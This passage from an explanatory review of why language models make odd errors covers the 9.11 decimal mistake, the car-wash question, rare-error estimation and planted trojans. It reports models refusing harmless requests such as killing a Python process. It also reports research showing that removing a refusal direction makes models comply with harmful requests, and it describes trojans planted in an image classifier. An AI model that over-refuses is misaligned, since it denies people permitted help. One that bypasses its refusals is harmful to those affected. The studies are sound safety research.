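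He had first suspected that the formatting tokens were drawing attention away from the numbers. They accounted for 75.6 per cent of layer 10's attention output in the failing format and 59.4 per cent in the working one. But changing their share directly had no effect on the answer, so he dropped the idea.

Sandoval's claims about which heads are needed contradict each other. He writes in the introduction that the repair requires all 32 heads and that no smaller set works even partially. In the abstract, he writes that any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads are enough, but that 7 always fail. According to one figure caption, each even-numbered head succeeds completely on its own, but a table lists no success for single heads. The most likely explanation is that the introduction describes an earlier stage of the work, since a later section sets out to explain why all 32 heads had *appeared* necessary.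 All of these statements still appear in the version he posted on 26 August 2025.

The claim about eight heads also has problems. Sandoval explains the threshold by saying that a correct comparison needs five particular features and that each even-numbered head supplies two or three of them. But if a group of eight heads supplies all five features, picking one head for each feature gives a group of at most five heads that also supplies them all. Some groups of seven or fewer should therefore succeed, unless a feature needs several heads at once, which he does not propose. He also reports testing every combination of even-numbered heads 50 times. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads, so groups of that size alone would require more than 640,000 runs, but the paper reports a total of "more than 3,000" trials.

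A more basic problem is that an appendix shows "Q" and "A" markers in the prompt for the working format, although the main text says that layout always fails. Until someone reruns the experiment, it isn't certain which format produces which answer.

Sandoval also tried five pairs of decimals, with these results.

| Pair | Plain format | "Q" and "A" format | Repair at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | right | wrong | works |
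| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | right | not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | right | right | not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | right | not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | unclear | wrong | fails |

He counts this as success on four of the five pairs. But the model had made the error on only two of them, and the repair fixed one.

The remaining result is narrower than the paper's claim but still interesting. For one question, the attention output at layer 10 seems to carry whatever makes the model answer differently in the two formats. The model may still compare the numbers elsewhere, because the copied output could carry only information about the format.

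### Digits and tokens

Neither account so far explains why the model favours 9.11. *Tokenization*, the splitting of text into tokens, offers a simple reason. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model often receives 9.11 as the three tokens "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9". On this account, the model puts 9.11 higher because it compares the last tokens, and 11 is more than 9.

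Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked at what a model does with such tokens. They trained *probes*, small read-out functions, to recover a number from the representations in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each probe looked for one digit, and expected to find the ten possible digits arranged around a circle like the hours on a clock. A digit *t* sits at the point

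(cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10))

and every decimal place has a circle of its own. For whole numbers below about 2,000, these probes recovered all the digits correctly 91 per cent of the time in Llama and 92 per cent in Mistral. Probes that treated the number as a single quantity on one large circle succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

The model's mistakes fit this explanation. When Levy and Geva asked Llama to compare whole numbers that differed in a single digit, it was wrong 6 per cent of the time if the units differed, 3 per cent if the tens did and 8 per cent if the hundreds did. A model that compared sizes directly should have made many more mistakes comparing 121 with 122 than comparing 121 with 921.

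To find out whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, and had the model add zero to the result. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and came close in about half. A comparable edit based on overall size worked less than 1 per cent of the time. So the digits have some influence on the output, but Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also represent the same number in other ways.

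Sandoval cites this work as a reason for the error, but storing digits separately does not by itself put 9.11 above 9.8. Comparing the two numbers digit by digit from the left gives the right answer, because 8 is greater than 1 in the tenths place. The error requires the digits to be lined up wrongly, which could happen in Llama because it has a single token for every whole number up to 999. The token "11" has a 1 in the tens place and the token "8" has no tens digit, so comparing them as whole numbers would favour 11. Levy and Geva did not test decimals, so this last step is a conjecture.

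The results in Sandoval's table are evidence against the idea that the model simply compares the digits after the point as whole numbers. If it did, it should have put 8.12 above 8.7, 7.85 above 7.9 and 3.25 above 3.4, but it got all three right in the failing format. The tokens can't fully explain the error either, because they stay the same when a researcher changes the format or switches off neurons, but the answer changes.

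### Which explanations can be true together

Most of the disagreement disappears if several processes inside the model push towards different answers. Rai, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found this in another simple error, when language models fail to close the brackets they have opened. Attention heads and neurons made their own separate predictions, some of them reliably right, and the model failed when the faulty ones outweighed the sound ones. (The interference in their title is between whole mechanisms, not between overlapping feature directions.)

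For decimals, one process would rank the numbers by value and another would rank them as verses, dates or whole numbers. The format of the prompt would affect which process determines the answer. Tokenization would then explain why a wrong ranking is possible, the neurons that Monitor flagged would be part of the process that produces it, and layer 10 would be one of the places where the format influences the outcome.

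Two of the stronger claims conflict. Sandoval describes the error as "irremediable entanglement", meaning that the neurons behind it are also needed for correct answers. He picked out eight neurons that were more active in the failing format and tried to steer them towards their values in the working one, but this never corrected the answer. However, when Meng and colleagues switched off 500 neurons, accuracy rose by 21 points. Sandoval's failure is weak evidence that no set of neurons would work, because eight may be too few and he chose them by comparing activity between formats, not by their effect on the answer.

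New pairs of numbers could answer some of the remaining questions. For example, 412.8 and 412.11 can't be dates, and they can't be Bible verses because no book of the Bible has more than 150 chapters. If the model makes as many errors on pairs like these, it can go wrong without associating the numbers with verses or dates. Writing 9.80 instead of 9.8 would keep the association with September 11 but give both numbers the same length. If the error then disappeared, that would suggest the cause is how the digits line up. Testing should also include each pair in both orders, because Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found that two small models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, nearly always named the second number regardless of its size. In the usual form of this question, the second number is the wrong answer.

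Yuchi and colleagues also provide a way to tell whether the comparison itself goes wrong or something later overrides it. They asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Yet a probe trained on its representation at the end of the question picked the larger number 95 per cent of the time. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) describes a similar gap in subtraction. Models including Llama-3.1-8B often gave the right digits but left off the minus sign, although probes of the final layer could tell almost perfectly whether the result was negative.

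The same may not hold for 9.8 and 9.11, since Yuchi and colleagues saw no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. Researchers could easily retrain the probe on decimals of unequal length. If the probe decoded the correct order while the model answered "9.11", the model would have compared the numbers correctly and a later step would have changed the result. If the probe also decoded the wrong order, the error would have occurred earlier, in how the model lines up the digits. As Yuchi and colleagues stress, a probe shows what a representation contains, not what the model uses, so researchers would still have to alter the representation and check whether the answer changes.

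Monitor's explanation also needs a test of this sort. If the verse neurons are responsible, they should have higher attributions in the failing format than in the working one, and Sandoval's repair at layer 10 should reduce the activity of verse neurons in later layers. Both experiments use the same public model, so one laboratory could combine them.

### Newer models

The strongest models now mostly avoid this error. In an undated poll, *Which number is larger?*, the AI software company Opper asked about 50 models to choose between 9.11 and 9.9. Of the 48 answers, 41 were correct. The seven wrong answers came mostly from older or smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, but also from Llama 3.3 70B and GLM 4.7 Flash. In a later Opper poll, *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all answered correctly.

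Each model answered once and in one format, which is weak evidence about an error that may depend on the format. The question had also been famous since 2024, so developers may have trained their models on it, which makes a correct answer weaker evidence of how a model handles other comparisons. GPT-4.1, which answered correctly in Opper's poll, still got about 6 per cent of the mixed-notation comparisons wrong when Yuchi and colleagues tested it.

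Some of the wrong answers came with explanations. GLM 4.7 Flash correctly aligned the numbers as 9.110 and 9.900, then stated that both had a 1 in the tenths place. Mistral Small worked out that 9.9 was larger but still answered 9.11. Such explanations are part of the model's output and may not reflect how it produced the answer, so researchers want to examine its activations directly.

### Putting activations into words

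Monitor can only describe an answer through single neurons, each with a fixed label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method, developed at Anthropic, that describes a model's whole representation at a given token in free text. It uses two more copies of the model. The verbalizer turns the representation *h* into a description *z*, and the reconstructor rebuilds the representation from *z* alone. Both are trained to reduce the error ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖², where *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. The trained systems account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the representations.

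One of the main case studies involves a misreading of ordinary text, though none concerns decimals. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. For one such message, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the first plausible clue, the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The same pattern appeared in four other conversations, each with a different language. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with replies left in the original language. From these pairs, the model had learned to detect signs that a person writing in English was really a speaker of another language.

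The researchers had already noticed the strange replies, so they used the tool to explain this error rather than to discover it. The same is true of the case most similar to the 9.11 error, an arithmetic problem on which Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 although its own working gave 24. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers, and they used the descriptions to investigate.

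The descriptions also often contain false claims about the text, and more training did not reduce the error rate. Claims about broad themes are right more often than claims about specifics, and claims that recur over several tokens are right more often than those that appear once. The verbalizer is a language model, so it might add an association that the representation does not contain. If a description of the token "11" mentioned Scripture, the association with Bible verses might be in Llama's representation or might come only from the verbalizer.

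An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggests a way to check this. They edited a description, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's representation. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse", along with the related words, altered the rhyme in a poem about half the time. For decimals, researchers could change a mention of verses to one of decimal places and see whether the model then puts 9.8 above 9.11. Fraser-Taliente's team has released trained versions for several open models, so outside researchers could try this on any of them that still makes the error.

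## How salient words override the question

In February 2026, a question about washing a car spread across social media. The user wants to wash a car, says that the car wash is 50 metres away, and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" Most chatbots said to walk, as the short distance suggests. But the user must drive because the car has to be at the car wash, a requirement that the question leaves unstated. Unlike the choice between 9.8 and 9.11, this question involves no calculation.

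Ordinary users found this error without help from another model. By 13 February the story had reached Taiwan. In *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*, 柯 (2026) reported for the news site ETtoday that ChatGPT had told a user on X to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, partly because the car might get dirty on the way. Gemini told a Taiwanese influencer to drive, and asked whether he planned to wash the car by telekinesis.

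Opper, the company behind the polls on 9.11, asked 53 models the question ten times each. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that five models answered "drive" every time and 33 never did. Perplexity's Sonar model answered "drive" in a first trial, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later runs it gave the same argument but answered "walk".

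The company also had 10,000 people answer the question, with two buttons and no context, and 71.5 per cent chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better. More than a quarter of the people made the same mistake as the models, so the question is a doubtful natural adversarial example. Some may have answered carelessly, and others may have assumed that walking was a real option because the user asked about it, which would make sense if the car were already there. A later study found that people who take more care do much better on questions of this kind.

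### Two terms that add up

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly the stated distance influenced the answers of seven open-weight models. They wrote six versions of each of three questions, about a car wash 100 metres away, a petrol station 50 metres away, and a tyre shop 80 metres away where the user needs a flat tyre replaced. They counted "drive" as correct in all 18. The tyre question least clearly has a single right answer, because driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea. The researchers list it elsewhere as an example of a plan with a broken precondition.

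The models did not write out their answers. Li and colleagues added the word "Final:" after each question and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. The score is

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

The scores are *log-odds*, and a positive score favours walking. A score of 2 makes "walk" about 7.4 times as probable as "drive", and each further point multiplies that ratio by about 2.7. Six of the seven models preferred "drive" on only 9 of their combined 108 prompts, and never on the car wash. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred it on 16 of 18.

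Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same models about going out for coffee, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If a model treated the car's presence as decisive, its score for the car wash would stay below zero at every distance. Instead, the score fell with distance much as it did for coffee, but from a lower starting point:

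*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) + δ

Here *d* is the distance and δ is the effect of the requirement. Depending on the model, δ averaged between −2.0 and −10.1. The following numbers are invented to show how the two terms combine when δ is −4.

| Distance | Preference for walking | Effect of the requirement | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | +6 | −4 | +2 | walk |
| 500 m | +5 | −4 | +1 | walk |
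| 2 km | +3 | −4 | −1 | drive |
| 10 km | −2 | −4 | −6 | drive |

The requirement counts against walking in every row, but it changes the answer only at 2 kilometres, where the preference for walking is weak enough. A second invented model with the same δ but a preference of only +1 at 50 metres would output "drive" at every distance. It would seem to understand the problem better, even though the requirement affects both models equally.

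The measured values follow this pattern. The last two columns give the first tested distance at which each model preferred to drive.

| Model | Car wash at 10 m | Coffee at 10 m | Average δ | Drives to car wash | Drives for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | −10.1 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | −4.9 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | −7.1 | 500 m | 3 km |
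| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | −2.9 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | −2.4 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | −2.0 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | −2.5 | 10 m | 500 m |

GPT-OSS-120B resembles the second invented model. Its δ is among the smallest, and it outputs "drive" because it only slightly favours walking even when the coffee shop is 10 metres away.

Li and colleagues call the effect of the requirement roughly constant, but this is only loosely true. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the two questions is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9 over all distances. They also point to the high correlation between the two curves, at least 0.80 in every model, but any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate. Their main conclusion does not rely on either claim. If the requirement were decisive, the score for the car wash would not vary with distance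 in this way, and six models would not favour the wrong answer at 100 metres.

Comparing the probabilities of two words also differs from asking a model for advice. GPT-OSS-20B still gives "walk" the higher probability when the coffee is 100 kilometres away, though it would be unlikely to recommend walking if it could think first. GPT-OSS-120B's success does not carry over to written answers. It said "drive" in one of Opper's ten runs, and when Li and colleagues let it answer freely, it got 31.7 per cent right on a wider set of questions where something has to be at the destination.

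That wider set extends beyond car washes, with 142 everyday questions in which an unstated requirement rules out the tempting answer. The 14 models tested got 84.2 per cent right on average. They scored 61.5 per cent on questions that required an object to be present, and between 81.7 and 93.3 per cent on other kinds, such as those where an object was too heavy to carry or a shop didn't offer the service. In 19 scenarios that each came in three versions, average accuracy rose from 70.0 to 76.1 to 84.3 per cent as the misleading detail became weaker.

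### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model that always says "drive" gets the car-wash question right. To catch this, Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions that differ by a few words. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the requirement, because a person can carry a lamp. The measure of interest is *selectivity*:

*S* = *p*(A) − *p*(R)

Here *p*(A) is how often the model chooses the more demanding option, such as driving, when the requirement applies, and *p*(R) is how often it does so when the requirement is removed. A model that always chooses driving scores 1 − 1 = 0.

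Human raters chose the demanding option 96.5 per cent of the time when the requirement applied and 9.8 per cent when it did not, so their selectivity was 0.867. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which those raters agreed. In July 2026 they asked ten models each question seven times. Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the demanding option when the requirement applied, but also chose it in 18 per cent of answers when it did not. GPT-5.4 chose it in 92 per cent of answers when the requirement applied and 31 per cent when it did not. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the raters, by less than 0.01.

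The models differed most on the 16 scenarios in which something had to be present. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of these right, while GPT-5.4 got 47 per cent right and Llama 4 Scout 28 per cent. On average, the models answered "drive" only 46 per cent of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few scenarios, but the gap between the best models and GPT-5.4 is too large to be explained by a few odd questions.

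There is less evidence on later models. In an undated Opper poll, each model answered the 50-metre question once. GPT-5.5's answer was to walk, and Claude Opus 4.8's was to drive because the car had to be there. Another answer was to drive because it would spare the user a walk "with a potentially wet car". As with 9.11, newer models' training data may have included the question, so a fair test would use new questions of the same kind, each paired with a similar question where walking is right.

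### Making the model state the goal

If a model's answer depends on the balance between two competing influences, changing the instructions might change the answer. Jo (2026) tested this in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question about the car wash 100 metres away 20 times under each set of instructions.

| Instructions | Said "drive" first |
|---|---|
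| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus a structure for reasoning | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser, structure and facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus simulated background material | 20 of 20 |

The structure is STAR, a formula for answering interview questions, which requires the model to describe the situation, task, action and result in that order. In all 17 successes, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in all three failures it described a task for the person. With the added facts, the model still usually said to walk, even though they included that the car was in the driveway, which was enough to answer the question.

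With 20 trials, a score of 17 is compatible with a true success rate from about 62 to 97 per cent, which is still clearly better than the result with facts alone. The later gains are less certain. Jo credits the user's details with 10 percentage points (from 17 to 19) and the background material with 5 (from 19 to 20), but these are differences of only two answers and one answer.

A second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. Given the same short instructions, the model correctly answered "drive" in all 20 trials, and then in all 100 trials of a second run. Jo had not tried the bare question on this model, so it might have answered correctly without the instructions. When Jo placed their reasoning structure inside the 60-line prompt of his interview-coaching product, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile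 and 6 of 20 with another.

Jo blames the failure on the model answering before it reasons. The long prompt tells the model to lead with specifics, which encourages it to commit to an answer early. A language model produces each word from the words before it, so the rest of the answer builds on an early "walk". In one manual test, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, and ended by telling the user to drive. This example fits his explanation well, but the long prompt also assigns the model the role of a job candidate and asks for most answers in 30 to 60 words. Moving the reasoning before the answer and changing nothing else would test the effect of order alone.

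Neither study included a question to which "walk" was the right answer, so the structure may have made the model more likely to answer "drive" whatever the errand. Li and colleagues checked for this by prompting four models in three ways: to think step by step, to list the conditions for success, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and prompt improved selectivity by more than chance would explain, and that gain was 0.04. None of the prompts raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on questions with a requirement by even half a percentage point, although it still missed about half of those that needed something to be present.

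The two sets of results may be less contradictory than they seem. Li and colleagues required an answer on the first line, before any visible reasoning, which is the order that Jo found harmful. A model that doesn't reason privately before it replies could follow an instruction to break down the goal only after it had chosen. Testing Jo's structure on the paired questions, with the answer last, would show whether stating the goal improves the decision or just makes models more likely to recommend driving.

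### Does the model misread the question?

Several observations suggest that a model that answers "walk" understands what the user wants but draws the wrong conclusion, rather than misunderstanding the request. In the runs without instructions, Sonnet 4.5 corrected 19 of 20 wrong answers when Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. The question was a strong hint, but the model could not have used it without knowing that a car wash needs a car. In one of Opper's runs, the same model wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking.

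Wu, Xue and colleagues (July 2026) tested for this behaviour on a larger scale in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* They gave 12 models 1,145 impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or fuelling an electric car at a petrol station. Each task includes numbers that invite a calculation. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and did not go on to plan the task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8 per cent of the time, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5 per cent. Eight of the models scored below 30 per cent.

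These scores do not measure everyday error rates, because Wu and colleagues used adversarial filtering. If a strong reasoning model detected the problem in a request too easily, another model rewrote the request to hide the problem better, so the requests are less natural than the original car-wash question.

Models often mentioned the problem and then complied anyway, as GPT-5.5 did in 21.7 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2 per cent of the responses that showed awareness of the problem, but that figure excludes responses in which it noticed the problem and passed. Including them lowers the share to roughly 60 per cent, which is still high.

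The researchers then took responses in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. More than 90 per cent of the new answers were correct. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge and the framing suppresses it. For these cases, the conclusion is almost true by construction, because the models had already shown that knowledge in their original responses. The experiment did not include the informative cases, in which a model never mentioned the problem.

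Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained probes on the internal representations of two open models to tell questions with an unstated requirement from matching questions without one. The probes were right 94.5 per cent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. The matching questions also differ in wording, so a probe might detect that rather than the requirement. The researchers tested each probe on scenarios it had not trained on, so it could not have relied on memorised wording, but it could still have relied on phrases common to many scenarios.

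Their second experiment provides stronger evidence. They ran the model on a version of each question that states the requirement outright, then copied the final token's representation at one layer into a run on the original question, much as Sandoval did with attention output. In Qwen3-14B, this moved the score towards the right answer by 6.4 on the log scale, multiplying that answer's relative probability by about 600. The same procedure changed the score by only 0.84 on questions without the requirement, so it did more than push the model towards one answer. Copying the representation had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B.

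Li, Krishnan and Padman interpret both results as failures to route knowledge into the decision. That is reasonable for Qwen3-14B. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use, or the model may use it at another layer or token. A null result from one place in the network doesn't show which is true.

The results of stating the requirement in words are consistent with the Qwen result. In the paired test, Li and colleagues added either a clause stating the requirement or an irrelevant clause of the same length. GPT-OSS-120B chose correctly 98.4 per cent of the time with the requirement stated and 86.0 per cent with the irrelevant clause. Llama 4 Scout scored 96.7 and 80.6 per cent. These models can therefore act on a requirement once it is explicit, and the irrelevant clauses rule out the extra words as the cause of the improvement.

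The evidence suggests that the models understand the words and often have the relevant fact available, but give it too little weight in the answer. This is closer to a reasoning failure than to a misreading in the narrow sense. The distinction is less clear in Jo's failures, where the model described the task as getting the person to the car wash and so answered a slightly different question from the one the user had asked.

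### Requests refused because of one word

A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a running program. Chat models have sometimes refused such requests, apparently because of the word "kill". This error is called a *false refusal*, or over-refusal. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which presumably contain that word more often than harmless ones do. Refusing whenever it appears is therefore a shortcut, much like associating snow with shovels.

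Paul Röttger and colleagues made these errors easy to measure with XSTest, a 2023 collection of safe requests that sound dangerous and unsafe requests in similar words. Without the unsafe requests, a model that agrees to everything would get a perfect score. The car-wash studies include questions without a requirement for the same reason. OR-Bench, by Justin Cui and colleagues, is a later, much larger collection written with the help of language models.

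Older open models could refuse at very high rates. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested them on a task about offensiveness, using prompts that allowed them not to give a rating. Gemma2-9B refused 39.65 per cent of the time, Llama3-8B 54.64 per cent and Llama2-13B 74.29 per cent. The same study found that prompt wording hardly affected refusals in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Because offensiveness is itself a sensitive subject, the high rates do not show how often a single word causes a refusal in ordinary use.

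Recent models rarely fail the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models once on each of 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, and described the classic over-refusal tests as "close to saturated". Developers have had years to train on these public prompts, so a model may have learned that killing a Python process is acceptable without learning to judge unfamiliar requests by their meaning.

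Refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts answers that look helpful but withhold the main information. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains a model partly on verdicts from GPT-5 mini, which is instructed to identify refusals by direct statements such as "I can't do that". A vague answer about managing software safely would be a refusal under the first definition but might well not be under the second.

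In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the internal representations of many open chat models controls refusal. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This explains how a model produces a refusal once something activates that direction, but not why "kill" would activate it when the next words are "a Python process".

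*Refuse without Refusal* investigates the cause by training models on the stock statement of refusal, the explanation that follows it, or both, and comparing how they respond to harmful requests and to harmless ones that sound harmful. It also removes individual tokens from a request to measure how much each contributes to the response, which is an appropriate way to test a claim about the effect of one word.

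A small extension would show whether the word and its context simply add up, as distance and requirement seem to in the car-wash question. Let *r* be the log-odds that a model refuses, and compare four requests that combine "kill" or "stop" with a process or a person:

*I* = [*r*(kill, person) − *r*(stop, person)] − [*r*(kill, process) − *r*(stop, process)]

The first bracket is the effect of "kill" when the object is a person, and the second is its effect when the object is a process. If a model takes context into account, the first effect should be large and the second close to zero, which makes *I* large. If "kill" raises the score by 3 in both cases, *I* is zero, and the model is adding up alarming words regardless of what they mean together.

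False refusals are more plausibly misreadings than the car-wash error is, because "kill" has two senses and a model could pick the wrong one. But a model might also identify the right sense and refuse out of excessive caution. *No for Some, Yes for Others* offers some evidence of excessive caution, since models refused more often when the prompt did not insist on an answer. Insisting on an answer doesn't change what the rest of the request means, so at least some of those refusals must have come from how the model decides whether to respond.

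## Why ordinary testing misses these errors

Researchers knew to test 9.11 and the car wash because users had already noticed the errors. An error nobody has noticed has to turn up in a test before anyone can study it, and finding a rare one may take more tests than anyone can run or check.

### The number of tests

Suppose a model makes a particular error on a random input with probability *p*. The chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once, this must fall to 5 per cent, which gives

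*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

To be fairly sure of seeing an error that affects one input in a hundred, a tester needs about 300 tests. For an error that affects one in a million, the number is about three million. If someone checks each answer in ten seconds, three million checks would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Even then, the error might appear only once, and a single wrong answer is easy to mistake for a random slip.

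Errors this rare still matter for a widely used model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million error happens a thousand times a day.

Errors that depend on a combination of features are even harder to find. With 10,000 features, there are about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. A person considering one pair a second without a break would need about 19 months for the pairs alone. A computer can list them easily, but the work on overlapping features in language models showed that such a list has so far been of little use for predicting what a model will do. Random testing doesn't help much either. If two objects each appear independently in one photograph in a thousand, they appear together in one in a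 million, so ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures would have about a 5 per cent chance of including the pair.

The formula also assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs the model will receive in use. If they don't, more tests may not help. COCO has few underwater photographs, so a larger sample of COCO would be unlikely to reveal that a detector mistakes a shark for an aeroplane. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that interpretability tools have the same limit, because a tool that explains a model's behaviour on a dataset can only cover the features in that dataset.

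### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so asking a question once can miss an error that the model makes only sometimes. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most probable word at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of the requests. An automatic judge marked the answers, and with so many samples, even one false alarm per 10,000 answers would badly inflate that figure. But the same judge found harmful answers from another model, Olmo-3-7B, to only 17.9 per cent of the requests, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the increase.

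Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use repeated sampling to forecast errors that a test is too small to show. They measure each question's *elicitation probability*, the share of its random answers that show the behaviour of interest, and look only at the worst questions. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one question in *n* reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large *n* the score

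ψ(*n*) = −log(−log *Q*(*n*))

rises in a straight line with log *n*. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten worst questions in the test and extend it to larger *n*. The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

| One question in | Elicitation probability *Q*(*n*) | −log₁₀ *Q*(*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.1% | 3 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1% | 2 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% | 1.33 |
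| 100,000 (forecast) | 12.9% | 0.89 |

The last column falls by a third between the two measured rows. The forecasts come from a straight line in ψ, which means that the column falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in *n*.

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous substances. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, that fell to 72 per cent, and the average miss was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the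 questions' scores was too low 72 per cent of the time.

The forecast is reliable only if the test questions come from the same source as the later ones and the ten worst already lie on the straight part of the curve. With only ten points, one odd question can tilt the line. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because checking a forecast for a billion questions would cost too much.

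Other methods make rare answers more common and then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily. If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a certain answer, they count that answer as a hundredth of one. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 samples to be fairly sure of seeing the behaviour once. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. They keep the prompts with the most severe results, search near them for worse ones, and multiply the probabilities of the stages, so that six stages of one in ten make one in a million. Their prompts are strings of tokens built from another model's embeddings, and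 they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the target model and shift their effort towards partly written answers that seem to be leading to the rare event.

All these methods require someone to define the error first. They could measure how often a model wrongly recommends walking to the car wash, but only after somebody has thought of that case. A search for inputs that cause a known failure can also find none. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often happens for the rarest outputs, and that the estimated probability then falls to zero.

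### Planting faults to test the search

A search for unknown errors is hard to score because nobody knows how many it missed. Casper and colleagues got around this by planting faults in an image classifier and measuring whether interpretability tools helped people find them. Each fault, called a *trojan* or *backdoor*, makes the classifier give a particular wrong output when the input contains a particular *trigger*.

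Researchers planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 by training it further on ImageNet with a few altered pictures or labels. Four triggers were small patches pasted into the picture, such as a smiley emoji, and four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as jaguar spots. The other four were ordinary objects that happened to be in the photograph, which are the closest to natural adversarial examples. For one of these, the researchers relabelled photographs containing a fork as "cicada", a kind of insect. Afterwards the network labelled 30.8 per cent of test pictures with a fork as cicadas, while its accuracy on clean pictures dropped by only 2.9 points.

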